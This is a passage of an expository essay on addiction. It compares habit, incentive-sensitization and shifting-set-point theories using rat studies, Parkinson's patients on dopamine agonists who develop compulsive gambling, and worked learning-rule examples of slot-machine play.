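Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025), in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, reject the comparison with racism, though they agree that social disadvantage contributes to addiction. They deny that habits are an intellectual defect, since nobody could hold a complicated conversation while driving without them. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of animal studies on alcohol, which found gradual transitions between planning and habit and treated habit and compulsion as separate. By this point Ersche was closer to Heinz's group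 than the dispute suggests, since both accept that habits contribute and that planning survives. Hogarth still doubts that habits play a significant part.

### Where habit and sensitized wanting make different predictions

Habit theory and incentive sensitization both explain why someone might pursue a drug they no longer enjoy much. Their predictions differ more clearly when circumstances change.

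| What happens | If seeking is a habit | If cues trigger sensitized wanting |
|---|---|---|
| The usual route to the drug is blocked | The practiced action fails and seeking should falter | The person looks for another route |
| The drug loses some of its worth | Seeking continues until experience changes it | Seeking may continue because the pull is amplified |
| The person meets a drug cue | The cue sets off the action practiced with it | The cue and the drug attract attention and effort |
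| The person feels no craving | Seeking can happen anyway | Seeking can happen anyway, but craving is common |

Habit and sensitized wanting differ most clearly when a person meets a new obstacle. Calling the usual dealer could be a habit, but the man has deleted the number, and asking around for a new dealer takes some thought. Robinson and Berridge emphasize that people with addictions often have to raise money, find a source and negotiate a purchase in circumstances that change daily. A fixed response to a stimulus cannot solve problems like these.

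In *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (2018), Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues, including Robinson, had rats solve a new and increasingly difficult puzzle each day to get cocaine, using sequences of lever presses, nose pokes and wheel turns. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Realistic Rodent Model of Drug Addiction* (2017), the rats still developed symptoms of addiction. Their cocaine seeking continued to involve the nucleus accumbens, and the experimenters saw no shift of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum.

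Blocking dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum increased these rats' seeking. Lüscher and colleagues suggest that the habit system had been active after all and was competing with planning. They also point out that Singer and colleagues punished the simple nose poke rats used to take cocaine, but never the puzzle solving they used to seek it. The experiment therefore shows that rats can develop addiction-like drug taking without a habit of seeking, but it leaves open whether seeking can become compulsive without one. It also doesn't establish sensitized wanting, since a rat that expected cocaine to be worth the effort would solve puzzles too.

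Devaluation does not cleanly separate the two theories. In the κ model's earlier example, multiplying by κ raised the pull of a drug cue from 1 to 3. If the drug then loses half its value and the animal takes this into account at once, the pull is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is still more than the pull of 1 that a fully valuable drug had before sensitization. The animal might therefore keep seeking the drug without any habit. If the drug lost all its value, the pull would be zero in this version of the model, and continued seeking would be better evidence of habit. In the version that adds log κ, a pull of about 1.1 would remain.

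This supports Robinson and Berridge's objection to how researchers define habit. Many define it by a lack of response to devaluation, so any action that continues afterward counts as a habit. But the animal may continue for other reasons, including strong wanting. Activity in the dorsal striatum, too, could reflect wanting as easily as habit. Rodents will work for stimulation of neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, and cocaine users with a larger dopamine response to drug cues in the dorsal striatum report more craving.

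Cues are important in both theories, but wanting can spread beyond the practiced action. Robinson and Berridge mention drug users who search for pebbles that look like lumps of the drug. This is easier to explain as attraction to anything that resembles the drug than as a practiced response to a familiar situation. Felt craving distinguishes the theories less well. Craving and drug cues predict later drug use, which fits wanting and deliberate choice better than a purely automatic habit. But people can also relapse without noticing any craving. Habit could explain this, and so could wanting, since Robinson and Berridge allow for unconscious wanting.

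Everitt and Robbins recognized that ordinary habits, like Guthrie's cigarette, aren't compulsive, since a person who notices one can usually stop. So they proposed that drug habits acquire a "Must Do!" quality. Robinson and Berridge answered that this sounds like strong motivation, in which case wanting explains the compulsion and habit explains only its form. Robbins replied that "Must Do!" might be a rationalization people add afterwards, and compared drug habits to the movements of Tourette's syndrome, which people feel compelled to make without being motivated to. Robinson and Berridge doubted that anyone experiences drug seeking as a tic. Other habit theorists proposed that people carry out drug habits to relieve the distress of not doing so, which again makes motivation part of the explanation.

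The idea of an incentive habit combines the two theories. In *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation*, rats learned to work for 15 minutes before cocaine arrived, and every tenth press produced a cue they associated with the drug. Their seeking came to depend on dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, as expected of a habit, but the attraction of the cue also sustained it. This fits Belin and Everitt's finding that the dorsal habit still needed the ventral striatum. Robinson and Berridge object that such schedules may not resemble how people get drugs, but someone who passes a familiar corner and sees a familiar face on the way to a dealer meets a similar series of cues.

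Repeated cocaine exposure can also strengthen both processes. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, the same rats became more responsive to reward cues and quicker to form habits. Finding either change in an addicted animal therefore doesn't show which one causes its drug seeking. A better test would start with rats that solve a new puzzle for cocaine each day, and then punish them with shocks for solving it. If some rats kept finding new solutions despite the shocks, that would show that compulsive seeking doesn't require a habit.

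## Dependence and the shifting baseline of reward

People who depend on alcohol or heroin feel terrible when they stop taking it, which is a simpler reason to continue than sensitized wanting or habit. Besides physical symptoms, alcohol withdrawal causes anxiety and low mood, and opioid withdrawal causes severe misery. Another drink or dose temporarily relieves these symptoms.

Someone can be dependent on a drug in this sense without being addicted to it. Ahmed (2012), in *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals*, gives the example of a baby whose mother is addicted to heroin. The baby goes through withdrawal after birth, so it is dependent but not addicted. He adds that adults who take a drug to avoid physical withdrawal may be acting rationally and voluntarily. Dependence still matters for the claim about fixed rewards, because repeated use may shift the baseline against which the brain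 judges the drug and everything else.

### A pleasure and its opponent

In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that a strong pleasure, which they called the a-process, sets off a b-process that pushes mood the other way. A person's mood is the sum of the two. Repeated use makes the b-process stronger and longer-lasting but doesn't change the a-process, and disuse weakens the b-process again.

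Suppose a drug's direct effect always lifts mood by 10 points. At first the b-process subtracts 2, so the user feels 8 above normal, then 2 below normal for a while after the drug wears off. If months of use strengthen the b-process to 9, the same dose lifts the user only 1 above normal and leaves them 9 below afterwards. In this theory, the stronger b-process accounts for both tolerance and withdrawal.

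Something similar happens with body temperature, which alcohol lowers. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) discusses an experiment in which animals got a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to counteract the alcohol before it arrived. If mood works the same way, walking into a familiar bar could make a drinker feel worse until the first drink.

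### A baseline that doesn't recover

Koob and Le Moal (2001), in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis*, argue that frequent use gives the b-process no time to fade. The user takes the next dose while their mood is still below normal, and each cycle leaves it a little lower. Koob and Le Moal call this allostasis, a term from physiology for staying stable by moving to a new set point. Someone under constant strain, for example, may have blood pressure that is steady but too high, and the damage builds up over time.

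One proposal is that during dependence, the brain's reward systems, which use dopamine and the brain's own opioids, become less active, while its stress systems become more active, especially those that use a chemical messenger called corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). Rats in withdrawal from alcohol or cocaine release more CRF in the central amygdala. Blocking CRF there reduced rats' anxiety during alcohol withdrawal and made opioid withdrawal less unpleasant for them.

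Researchers can estimate the baseline with electrodes like those Olds used, by finding the weakest current a rat will work for. Rats need a stronger current during withdrawal from cocaine, opioids, alcohol or nicotine, in some cases for up to a week. Since the current is not a drug, this suggests that other rewards have lost some of their effect too.

The drug itself may become more valuable in this state. *Motivating Effects of Negative-hedonic Valence Encoded in Engrams* reports that rats without dependence were in a positive state while taking alcohol, whereas dependent rats were in a strongly negative state during withdrawal. The researchers presume that relief from this negative state made alcohol more attractive, which led to more drinking and then worse withdrawal.

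### One hour or six hours of cocaine

In 1998 Serge Ahmed and George Koob trained rats to press a lever for cocaine, then gave some of them access for one hour a day and others for six. The one-hour rats took a low and stable amount, while the six-hour rats took more and more. The six-hour rats' intake in the first hour also rose from session to session, so the longer sessions alone don't explain the increase.

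In Ahmed and Koob's follow-up, *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* (1999), the six-hour rats eventually took 200 percent more cocaine in the first hour than the one-hour rats. Ahmed and Koob also varied the dose per injection over an eightfold range. Both groups took fewer injections when the doses were larger, which kept their total intake fairly constant, but the six-hour rats kept theirs nearly twice as high, as if their set point for the drug had risen. When Ahmed and Koob cut the six-hour rats' access back to one hour, the rats' intake fell very slowly and was still raised two months later.

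*Animal models of compulsive cocaine use* describes a 2002 experiment in which rats given six hours of daily access to cocaine also came to need more current before they would work for brain stimulation. According to *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, this change came before the rise in cocaine intake and correlated closely with it. *The dark side of emotion* reports similar results for methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine.

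Ahmed estimates that about 70 percent of rats with extended access escalate their cocaine use, compared with about 12 percent of rats with limited access. He also warns that rats in these experiments have nothing else to do, so taking more cocaine doesn't prove that they have lost control.

*Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* found that intake in genetically varied rats rose during short sessions too, from the second one onwards. Part of this early rise may come from rats learning to use the lever, but the researchers attribute escalation to stronger wanting, which would make a shifting baseline less important.

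### Reward as the closing of a gap

Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning describes a baseline mathematically. In the theory, the body has set points for variables such as temperature and blood sugar. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to a set point, and punishing to the extent that it moves the body further away.

In a simple version, discomfort equals the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10, a person's level is 8, and each dose of a drug raises that level by 2. The first dose reduces discomfort from 4 to 0, so its reward is 4. A second dose raises the level to 12 and discomfort back to 4, so its reward is −4. Now suppose that repeated use has moved the set point to 14.

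| Dose | Level before | Level after | Reward, set point 10 | Reward, set point 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | −4 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | −12 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | −20 | −4 |

Three doses now pay where one did before. In general, if the level is below the set point by a gap g, a dose of size d earns

g² − (g − d)² = d(2g − d)

A dose therefore gives a positive reward only if the gap is more than half the size of the dose. With doses of 2, raising the set point by 4 adds 16 to the reward from every dose.

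The user now gets a total reward of 36 instead of 4, a ninefold increase, but ends up no better off because discomfort falls to 0 in both cases. The extra reward comes from relieving discomfort that earlier use created, so judging the drug by reward alone would overstate its benefit.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward is equivalent to staying close to the set point if the animal discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the difference between the first and last discomfort, so a dangerous detour doesn't lower the total. But the proof treats the set point as fixed. If drug use can shift it, an animal can earn plenty of reward while its body moves further from its original state.

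### A cocaine set point that moves

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory to Ahmed and Koob's rats. In the model, cocaine quickly raises an internal level that probably reflects dopamine's effects in the striatum. Each infusion also raises the set point slightly, and abstinence slowly lowers it. With one hour of access a day, the set point recovers before the next session, but with six hours it doesn't fully recover. In the simulations, the set point begins to climb from day to day once sessions last longer than about three hours.

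Maintaining a higher set point also takes more cocaine. If the body clears a constant fraction of the drug each hour, keeping the level 6 units above its drug-free value takes three times as much cocaine as keeping it 2 units above.

Keramati and colleagues tested a prediction of the half-dose rule. A rat that is used to large doses should let its level fall well below the set point before taking another dose, because an earlier one would overshoot. If the experimenters then shrink the dose without warning, the next injection won't close the gap, so the rat should take several in quick succession before settling into a steady rhythm. In earlier models, rats take a dose as soon as their level falls below the set point, so those models predicted no such burst. When the researchers cut the dose to an eighth for 21 rats, the first two intervals between injections were shorter than later ones.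 This supports the model, though a rat might also take doses faster because a weak dose frustrates it.

The model can also explain some persistence after punishment. Shocks quickly suppressed cocaine taking in both one-hour and six-hour rats. After the shocks ended, the six-hour rats returned to their old rate within 45 minutes, while the one-hour rats were still taking less three sessions later. In the worked example, a rat that expects a shock worth −10 has no reason to press for a dose worth 4, but it does have reason to press for a dose worth 20, and if it presses, it discovers that the shocks have stopped.

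Keramati and colleagues think these rats are planning, because they still space their injections evenly after their intake has escalated. A rat acting on a habit learned slowly from reward would keep pressing after it had overshot the set point, then wait until long after it needed more to press again.

The model does not easily explain why anyone starts taking drugs. An animal already at its set point would get a reward of −4 from its first dose, yet most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine. Keramati and colleagues suggest that living in a bare cage leaves rats below their set point, and they cite studies in which richer surroundings reduced drug use. But they admit that there is no objective measure of this deficit apart from drug taking itself, which makes the explanation hard to test.

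### Relapse after withdrawal has ended

Robinson and Berridge argue that if addiction were mainly an escape from distress, relieving the distress should end it. Late relapses and the often mild withdrawal from cocaine are evidence against that explanation. Koob and Le Moal report that outpatients may have severe depression, irritability and anxiety for several hours or days after they stop using cocaine, but that inpatients' symptoms are generally much milder. Robinson and Berridge cite a study that found no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. A theory based on withdrawal fits alcohol and opioids better than cocaine, even though much of the detailed evidence for a moving set point comes from cocaine.

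Koob and Le Moal agree that the physical symptoms of withdrawal may have little to do with why people take drugs. They focus more on slower changes in the stress systems, which they think may continue long after the symptoms end. Someone in this state could feel fairly normal but cope less well with an argument or a bad week at work. Hogarth's account, in which distress makes a drug seem more worthwhile, would also predict relapse at such a time, but it doesn't require a lasting change in the brain.

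There is some evidence of lasting changes. *Neuroplasticity of the extended amygdala in opioid withdrawal and prolonged opioid abstinence* reviews such changes in connected brain regions, including the central amygdala. *Protracted Abstinence From Extended Cocaine Self-Administration Is Associated With Hypodopaminergic Activity* found reduced dopamine activity in the ventral tegmental area of rats long after they stopped taking cocaine. These results make the reply plausible, but they don't show that the changes cause relapse in people years later.

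CRF may strengthen wanting as well as produce distress. Robinson and Berridge point out that food also triggers its release in the central amygdala. Stimulating CRF signals in parts of the reward system can make rats work harder for food or drugs, and the rats may even seek out the stimulation. But rats avoid places where they received CRF injections into the brain's fluid-filled spaces, so CRF's effects may depend on where it acts. Even if CRF activity stayed high for years, relapse could result from stronger wanting instead of distress.

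The moving set point explains rapid relapse better than late relapse. In one simulation by Keramati and colleagues, simulated rats stop seeking cocaine after ten days in which pressing the lever brings nothing, but their set point hardly falls. The model predicts that if cocaine became available again, they would return to their old heavy intake within one six-hour session. The man who looks for a dealer after two weeks could be in this position, with the worst of withdrawal over but his set point still high. After several years of abstinence his set point should have recovered, so something else would have to explain a relapse.

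### What counts as an unchanged reward function

In the worked example, reward is the reduction in squared distance from the set point, both before and after the set point moves. But a dose taken at a level of 12 gives a reward of −12 before the move and 4 after it. Whether the reward function has changed depends on whether the set point is part of the function or one of its inputs.

If we treated the set point as an input, like hunger, we could do the same with anything else that a drug changes. The reward function would then count as fixed whatever happened, so calling it fixed would not help us predict which goals a learner might develop.

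A more informative question is what moves an input, how far it can go and whether it comes back. Eating reduces hunger, which removes the reason to eat more. Taking cocaine temporarily closes the gap to the set point but also raises the set point, which makes later doses more rewarding and leads to more use. Keramati and colleagues put an upper limit on the set point, so this escalation can't continue forever. If the limit in the example were 14, a dose taken at a level of 8 could never give a reward above 20. Reward would still be bounded, but the bound would be five times the reward of 4 that someone would have measured at the start.

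A moving set point is not a fault in itself. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* quotes Sterling and Eyer's original definition of allostasis, which includes "continuous readjustment of all parameters toward new setpoints". A body that never adjusted its set points would cope badly with a changing world, so a useful standard must allow some kinds of change and exclude others.

If the set point is part of the reward system, dependence changes that system, and the third premise of the argument for fixed rewards fails. If the set point is an input to the system, the third premise can hold. The second can hold too, because the user may correctly predict that a third dose will now bring relief. But the first premise then fails, because drug use has put the body in a state where the unchanged rule rewards taking more of the drug.

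## Parkinson's patients who begin to gamble on dopamine drugs

Researchers usually study cocaine users years after their first dose, when it is hard to tell what the drug has changed. Treatment for Parkinson's disease is closer to an experiment. The disease kills neurons that make dopamine, which leaves people slow and stiff, and doctors prescribe drugs that restore dopamine signalling. Levodopa turns into dopamine in the brain, while dopamine agonists act directly on dopamine receptors. The patients are typically in their sixties, with settled habits, and take the drugs to help them move. Some then begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively.

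Parkinson's disease alone doesn't seem to cause the gambling. *Untreated Parkinson's Disease Patients No More Likely to Have Impulse Control Disorders* (Penn Today, 2013) reports that 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken dopamine drugs were no more impulsive than 143 healthy people. Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues write in *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (2026) that people who take dopamine agonists for other conditions, such as restless legs syndrome, can develop the same compulsions. The compulsions are less common in these people than in Parkinson's patients, so the disease may make people more vulnerable to the drugs.

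Doctors choose who gets which drug, so this isn't a true experiment. According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), younger patients are more likely both to receive agonists and to have these compulsions.

### Compulsive gambling and compulsive medicine-taking

Neurologists distinguish two syndromes. One is impulse control disorders, which include compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Some researchers also count excessive absorption in a hobby and punding, which means repeating a pointless activity, such as sorting objects, for hours. Dopamine agonists are the usual trigger, though levodopa alone can also cause them. Gambling and sexual compulsions are more common in men, and compulsive buying and binge eating are more common in women.

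In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, patients overuse the medicine itself, usually levodopa or apomorphine, a fast-acting agonist. Fleury and colleagues put the syndrome's frequency at 3 to 5 percent. These patients crave the medicine, raise their own doses, deny having a problem and become miserable as each dose wears off. Robinson and Berridge mention patients who visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Later studies found that the craving can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose, which relief from withdrawal doesn't easily explain. Researchers had earlier assumed that patients craved levodopa only when they were short of it.

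### From 4 percent to 52 percent

In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada who had taken Parkinson's medication for at least a year. They assessed each patient once. Penn Medicine reports that 17.1 percent of the patients on dopamine agonists had an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 percent of the others.

In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years, interviewing them annually. Of the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, 94 (31 percent) developed one. Because many patients were in the study for less than five years, Corvol and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that 46 percent would develop a disorder within five years. The estimate was 52 percent for patients who had ever taken a dopamine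 agonist and 12 percent for those who never had. Higher agonist doses and longer treatment were associated with more disorders, but levodopa was not strongly associated with them.

In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (2020), Binck, Pauly and colleagues report figures from Luxembourg that are close to Weintraub's.

| Study | What it counted | With agonists | Without agonists |
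|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub and colleagues | Disorders at one assessment | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Binck and colleagues | Disorders at one assessment | 15.4% | 6.9% |
| Corvol and colleagues | New disorders over five years | 51.5% | 12.4% |

Much of the difference comes from counting new cases over time. Among patients who had taken agonists, Corvol's team found about 119 new cases per 1,000 people per year. A constant yearly risk of 12 percent adds up to 47 percent over five years, a total that includes anyone who later recovers. When the study began, 19.7 percent of the patients had a disorder, not far from Weintraub's figure for agonist users.

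But that share had risen to 32.8 percent after five years, so the way cases were counted doesn't explain the whole difference. About 87 percent of Corvol's patients had taken an agonist, and they were fairly young, with an average age of 62. The American Academy of Neurology warns that the study may therefore overestimate how common the disorders are. The measure probably matters less, because Corvol's team used a single item from a standard rating scale, according to The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders*, and Binck and colleagues got much lower figures with the same item.

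Robinson and Berridge write that "up to 45%" of patients on agonists may experience strong new urges, but they cite Corvol's study, so this isn't independent evidence for a high figure. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also found about 45 percent, but its figure also includes hobbyism and compulsive use of medication. Only 4.2 percent of its patients reported pathological gambling, while 23.2 percent reported binge eating.

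At the other extreme, *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients in Shanghai* (Wang, Wei and Xiao, 2016) found these disorders in only 9 of 217 patients, or about 4 percent. A specialist had to confirm each case in a further interview. In any country, some patients may be too ashamed to tell a doctor about a new gambling habit, or may not connect it with a drug they take for stiffness.

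### How a losing bet can look good

In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues proposed that dopamine drugs change how people learn from good and bad results. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017) describe the experiment in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease*. Patients repeatedly chose between two Japanese characters. The computer marked one correct on 80 percent of trials and the other on 20 percent. Two other pairs had less extreme odds. The patients then saw the characters in new combinations, without feedback. Those on medication were better at choosing the best character, and those off medication were better at avoiding the worst.

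Frank proposed that the rise in dopamine after a better-than-expected result strengthens one pathway through the striatum, while the dip after a disappointment strengthens another. Medication that keeps dopamine signalling high would help the first pathway and partly mask the dips that strengthen the second.

The learning rule from earlier can show what this would do to a gambler. Suppose a bet wins 1 unit 40 percent of the time and loses 1 unit the other 60 percent. On average it loses 0.2. Now let the learning rate be α₊ when the prediction error is positive and α₋ when it is negative. The learned value settles around the point where the average upward and downward corrections cancel:

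V = (0.4α₊ − 0.6α₋) / (0.4α₊ + 0.6α₋)

| Learning rate after gains | Learning rate after losses | Learned value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | +0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.71 |

With the rates in the middle row, a first win raises the value from 0 to 0.2. A loss then produces an error of −1.2 but lowers the value by only 0.06, to 0.14. The gambler notices every loss but learns too little from it. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the value keeps returning to about 0.45 however much money the bets lose. For this bet, the learned value rises above zero once the learning rate for gains is just over one and a half times the rate for losses.

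The distortion depends on uncertain outcomes. If every round lost exactly 0.2, the learned value would reach −0.2 with any of these learning rates, though at different speeds. Unequal learning therefore explains gambling more readily than binge eating, because food tastes good fairly reliably. It could still contribute if someone learned too little from the debt or weight gain that follows.

### Does the drug change learning or choosing?

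Grogan and colleagues failed to reproduce Frank's result in three experiments with 18 patients each. The third copied the original procedure, but its patients had learned so little that they chose almost at random, so it was a weak test. In the other two, which used an easier version, patients reached nearly 80 percent accuracy during training, but medication still made no difference to whether they learned more from good or bad results. Grogan and colleagues also list many studies that found at least part of Frank's pattern, and suggest that the effect may therefore be weak.

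The drug might also act when people choose rather than when they learn. In one earlier study, medication during the final test made patients favour the most rewarded option, but medication during learning did not. In another, patients first learned, without rewards, which shape followed each symbol. They then found out that one shape meant winning money and the other meant losing it. Medicated patients still did better with the most rewarded symbol and worse with the most punished one. A medicated gambler could therefore have learned that a bet is worth −0.2 and still give too much weight to its possible gains.

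Dopamine agonists seem to change how people learn even when they have no compulsions. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that young patients taking them for the first time learned better from reward and worse from punishment. None of these patients had addictive behaviours, so unequal learning can't be enough on its own to cause them.

Something else must distinguish the patients who develop compulsions. The review *Disordered gambling* describes experiments by Voon and colleagues with patients who gambled or shopped compulsively. Agonists increased prediction-error signals for gains in the ventral striatum of these patients, but decreased them in other Parkinson's patients. Agonists also made the compulsive patients take more risks for possible gains, without changing how averse they were to losses. These results support the part of Frank's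 account about gains better than the part about losses.

In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) propose instead that patients gamble for bigger wins to make up for a dulled response to reward. Healthy volunteers chose riskier lotteries after taking the agonist pramipexole than after a placebo, but their brains' reward systems responded less to unexpectedly large wins. Voon saw a similar dulling in patients without compulsions, so it may be the drug's usual effect. Still, the volunteers' choices suggest that risk taking can increase without a stronger response to gains.

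Another possibility is that the dose is right for one part of the brain but too high for another. Early in the disease, dopamine loss is worst in the dorsal striatum, which helps control movement, and milder in the ventral striatum. A dose that restores movement may therefore overstimulate the ventral striatum. Agonists also bind strongly to D3 receptors, which are plentiful there.

### Wanting the medicine without liking it more

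Several research groups have looked for unusual dopamine release using brain scans with raclopride, a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors. When less tracer binds, they infer that the brain has released more dopamine.

Robinson and Berridge describe two such studies. In one, levodopa raised dopamine release more in patients with behavioural addictions or medicine overuse than in other patients while they looked at pictures related to their addiction. In the other, dopamine release in patients who overused levodopa correlated with how compulsively they said they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it. Robinson and Berridge add that overusers don't necessarily like their medicine more than other patients. Both results fit their incentive sensitization theory.

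Patients with too little dopamine resemble Berridge's rats without dopamine. Even patients who had become apathetic about rewards gave normal ratings to the taste of sugar or milkshakes.

The scans are suggestive, but the groups were small. *Dopaminergic and Clinical Correlates of Pathological Gambling in Parkinson's Disease* (Callesen, Hansen and colleagues, 2013) reports signs of dopamine release in a single patient during a gambling task. Fleury and colleagues consider the evidence strongest for medicine overuse and less consistent for impulse control disorders. Like other comparisons made after an addiction has begun, these scans can't show whether the strong dopamine response came first.

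Pleasure may still help a compulsion begin, even if it doesn't increase as the compulsion develops. Some patients feel euphoric after a dose and anxious or low when it wears off. In the only study to follow such patients over time, they were more likely than others to develop either syndrome, and the euphoria was a better predictor than the low mood. That difference is a problem for theories that rely on relief from distress.

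### Reducing the dose

If the drug maintains the compulsion, stopping it should help, and it usually seems to, though slowly. Corvol's team followed 30 patients with impulse control disorders who stopped taking agonists, and half no longer had a disorder after a year. The European survey found that most of these behaviours were less common in patients who had stopped agonists than in those still taking them, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

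The slow recovery is a clue to the mechanism. If an agonist only amplified wanting while it was in the body, compulsions should fade soon after the drug cleared. Compulsions driven by learned values would last longer. In the worked example, suppose both learning rates return to 0.1 when the learned value of the bet is 0.45. On average, the gambler would have to place 12 more bets before the value fell below zero, and someone who stopped betting would not correct it at all. Lasting sensitization could also delay recovery. But Corvol's team saw patients only once a year, so the study can't separate these explanations.

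*Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reviews research on patients whose doctors could lower their medication after implanting electrodes to treat their movement problems. In one study, patients whose doses were cut more also recovered more of their ability to learn from negative feedback. Frank's account predicts this, although the surgery may also have affected their learning.

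When patients stop taking a dopamine agonist, stiffness and slowness can return, so doctors often rely more on levodopa. Some patients also develop anxiety, depression and craving that levodopa doesn't relieve, a condition known as dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome. The withdrawal can make a patient with a gambling problem reluctant to give up the drug that caused it.

Other cases persist. Baig, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD*, found that many patients' compulsions continued or worsened. Half of Corvol's 30 patients still had a disorder a year after stopping the drug. Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, describe the long-term outlook as poorly studied.

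### How far the comparison with addiction goes

Fleury and colleagues argue that overuse of dopamine drugs closely resembles drug addiction, since patients crave the drug, escalate their doses and continue despite harm. Compulsive gambling in patients taking dopamine agonists resembles ordinary gambling disorder, but Fleury and colleagues warn against treating compulsive shopping, eating, sex and punding as one condition with one cause.

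Before their compulsions began, the affected patients were more attracted to novelty and reward, and less sensitive to punishment, than other patients. People with drug addictions often have the same traits, as do their relatives who don't use drugs. The gambling therefore depends on existing traits as well as the medication, which helps to explain why many patients take agonists without trouble.

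The comparison is weaker for how the problem starts. These patients are older than most people who become addicted, and the disease damages several chemical systems in their brains besides dopamine. A doctor prescribes their drug, so they don't have to find a dealer, and fewer places and people remind them of it. The man who deleted his dealer's number has years of such reminders. Researchers can learn from Parkinson's patients what altered dopamine signalling does to motivation, but they can learn little about how poverty, friends or familiar places contribute to addiction.

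### The same rewards in a different balance

Nothing suggests that a dopamine agonist adds gambling to a person's inborn rewards. Money, food and sex were already rewarding before treatment. In the worked example, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1 throughout, yet the learned value of the bet changes from −0.2 to +0.45. A learner with equal learning rates for wins and losses would reach that value only if each win paid about 2.6 instead of 1. Checking only the list of rewards would therefore miss a change that affects behaviour as much as more than doubling the payout from a win.

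Changing the strength of everything equally would have been much less harmful. If both learning rates doubled, the bet would still be worth −0.2. If all gains and losses doubled, it would be worth −0.4, still a reason not to play. Tripling the pull of a casino wouldn't necessarily make someone go in if the dread of debt tripled too. The danger comes from a drug that strengthens gains more than losses, or attraction more than restraint.

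The third premise of the argument for fixed rewards fails here, because the drug alters the machinery that learns from rewards or turns them into action. Value mismatch can follow if the patient then learns to value gambling too highly. The unchanged rewards still seem to set some limits, since most of these compulsions involve things people commonly enjoy. Punding, in which a patient may spend the night sorting objects for no evident reward, is harder to fit within those limits.

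## Gambling machines

Most people who gamble compulsively have never taken a dopamine drug. A slot machine delivers no chemical, so any reward signal that reaches the player's learning system comes from ordinary experience, mainly money, pictures and sounds.

The machine also pays back less than it takes in. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* that gamblers widely accept that the house always wins. If learned values track reward, people who play often should learn that playing loses money, and stop.

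Many players may be paying for entertainment. Someone who loses 10 pence a spin and gets 15 pence worth of fun has valued the game correctly. This can explain why a contented player continues, but not why someone keeps playing after losing the rent and swearing to stop.

### Five losses to undo one win

Suppose each play costs 1 and returns 9 with a probability of 0.1, so the average loss is 0.1 per play. A gambler with a learning rate of 0.2 has learned this value, −0.1, exactly. He plays once anyway because his friends are playing, and he wins. His net gain is 8, so the prediction error is 8.1 and the learned value rises by 1.62, to 1.52. Each loss after that moves the value a fifth of the way towards −1.

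| Losses in a row since the win | Learned value of a play |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.17 |

It takes five losses in a row to bring the value below zero, and there is a 41 percent chance of at least one win in any five plays, which pushes the value up again.

Single results vary far more than the 0.1 the gambler is trying to detect. Over a long period of play, his estimate is typically off by about 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.02, it would still be off by about 0.27. Keeping careful accounts for an evening wouldn't settle whether the bet loses money either. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) reports that slot players spin about once every three to six seconds. At one spin every five seconds, an hour of this bet means 720 plays and an average loss of 72 stakes,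 yet about 15 percent of players would finish the hour ahead.

So the ordinary learning rule explains why someone keeps playing after a win, but not why they keep playing through years of losses. Sooner or later, a long enough losing run takes the value of playing below zero, and the gambler stops and has no more wins to revive his interest. The rule is even worse at explaining why people chase losses by gambling more to win back what they have lost. In the table, every loss makes the next play less attractive, but for someone chasing losses, they are the reason to play.

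### Lottery tickets and online slots

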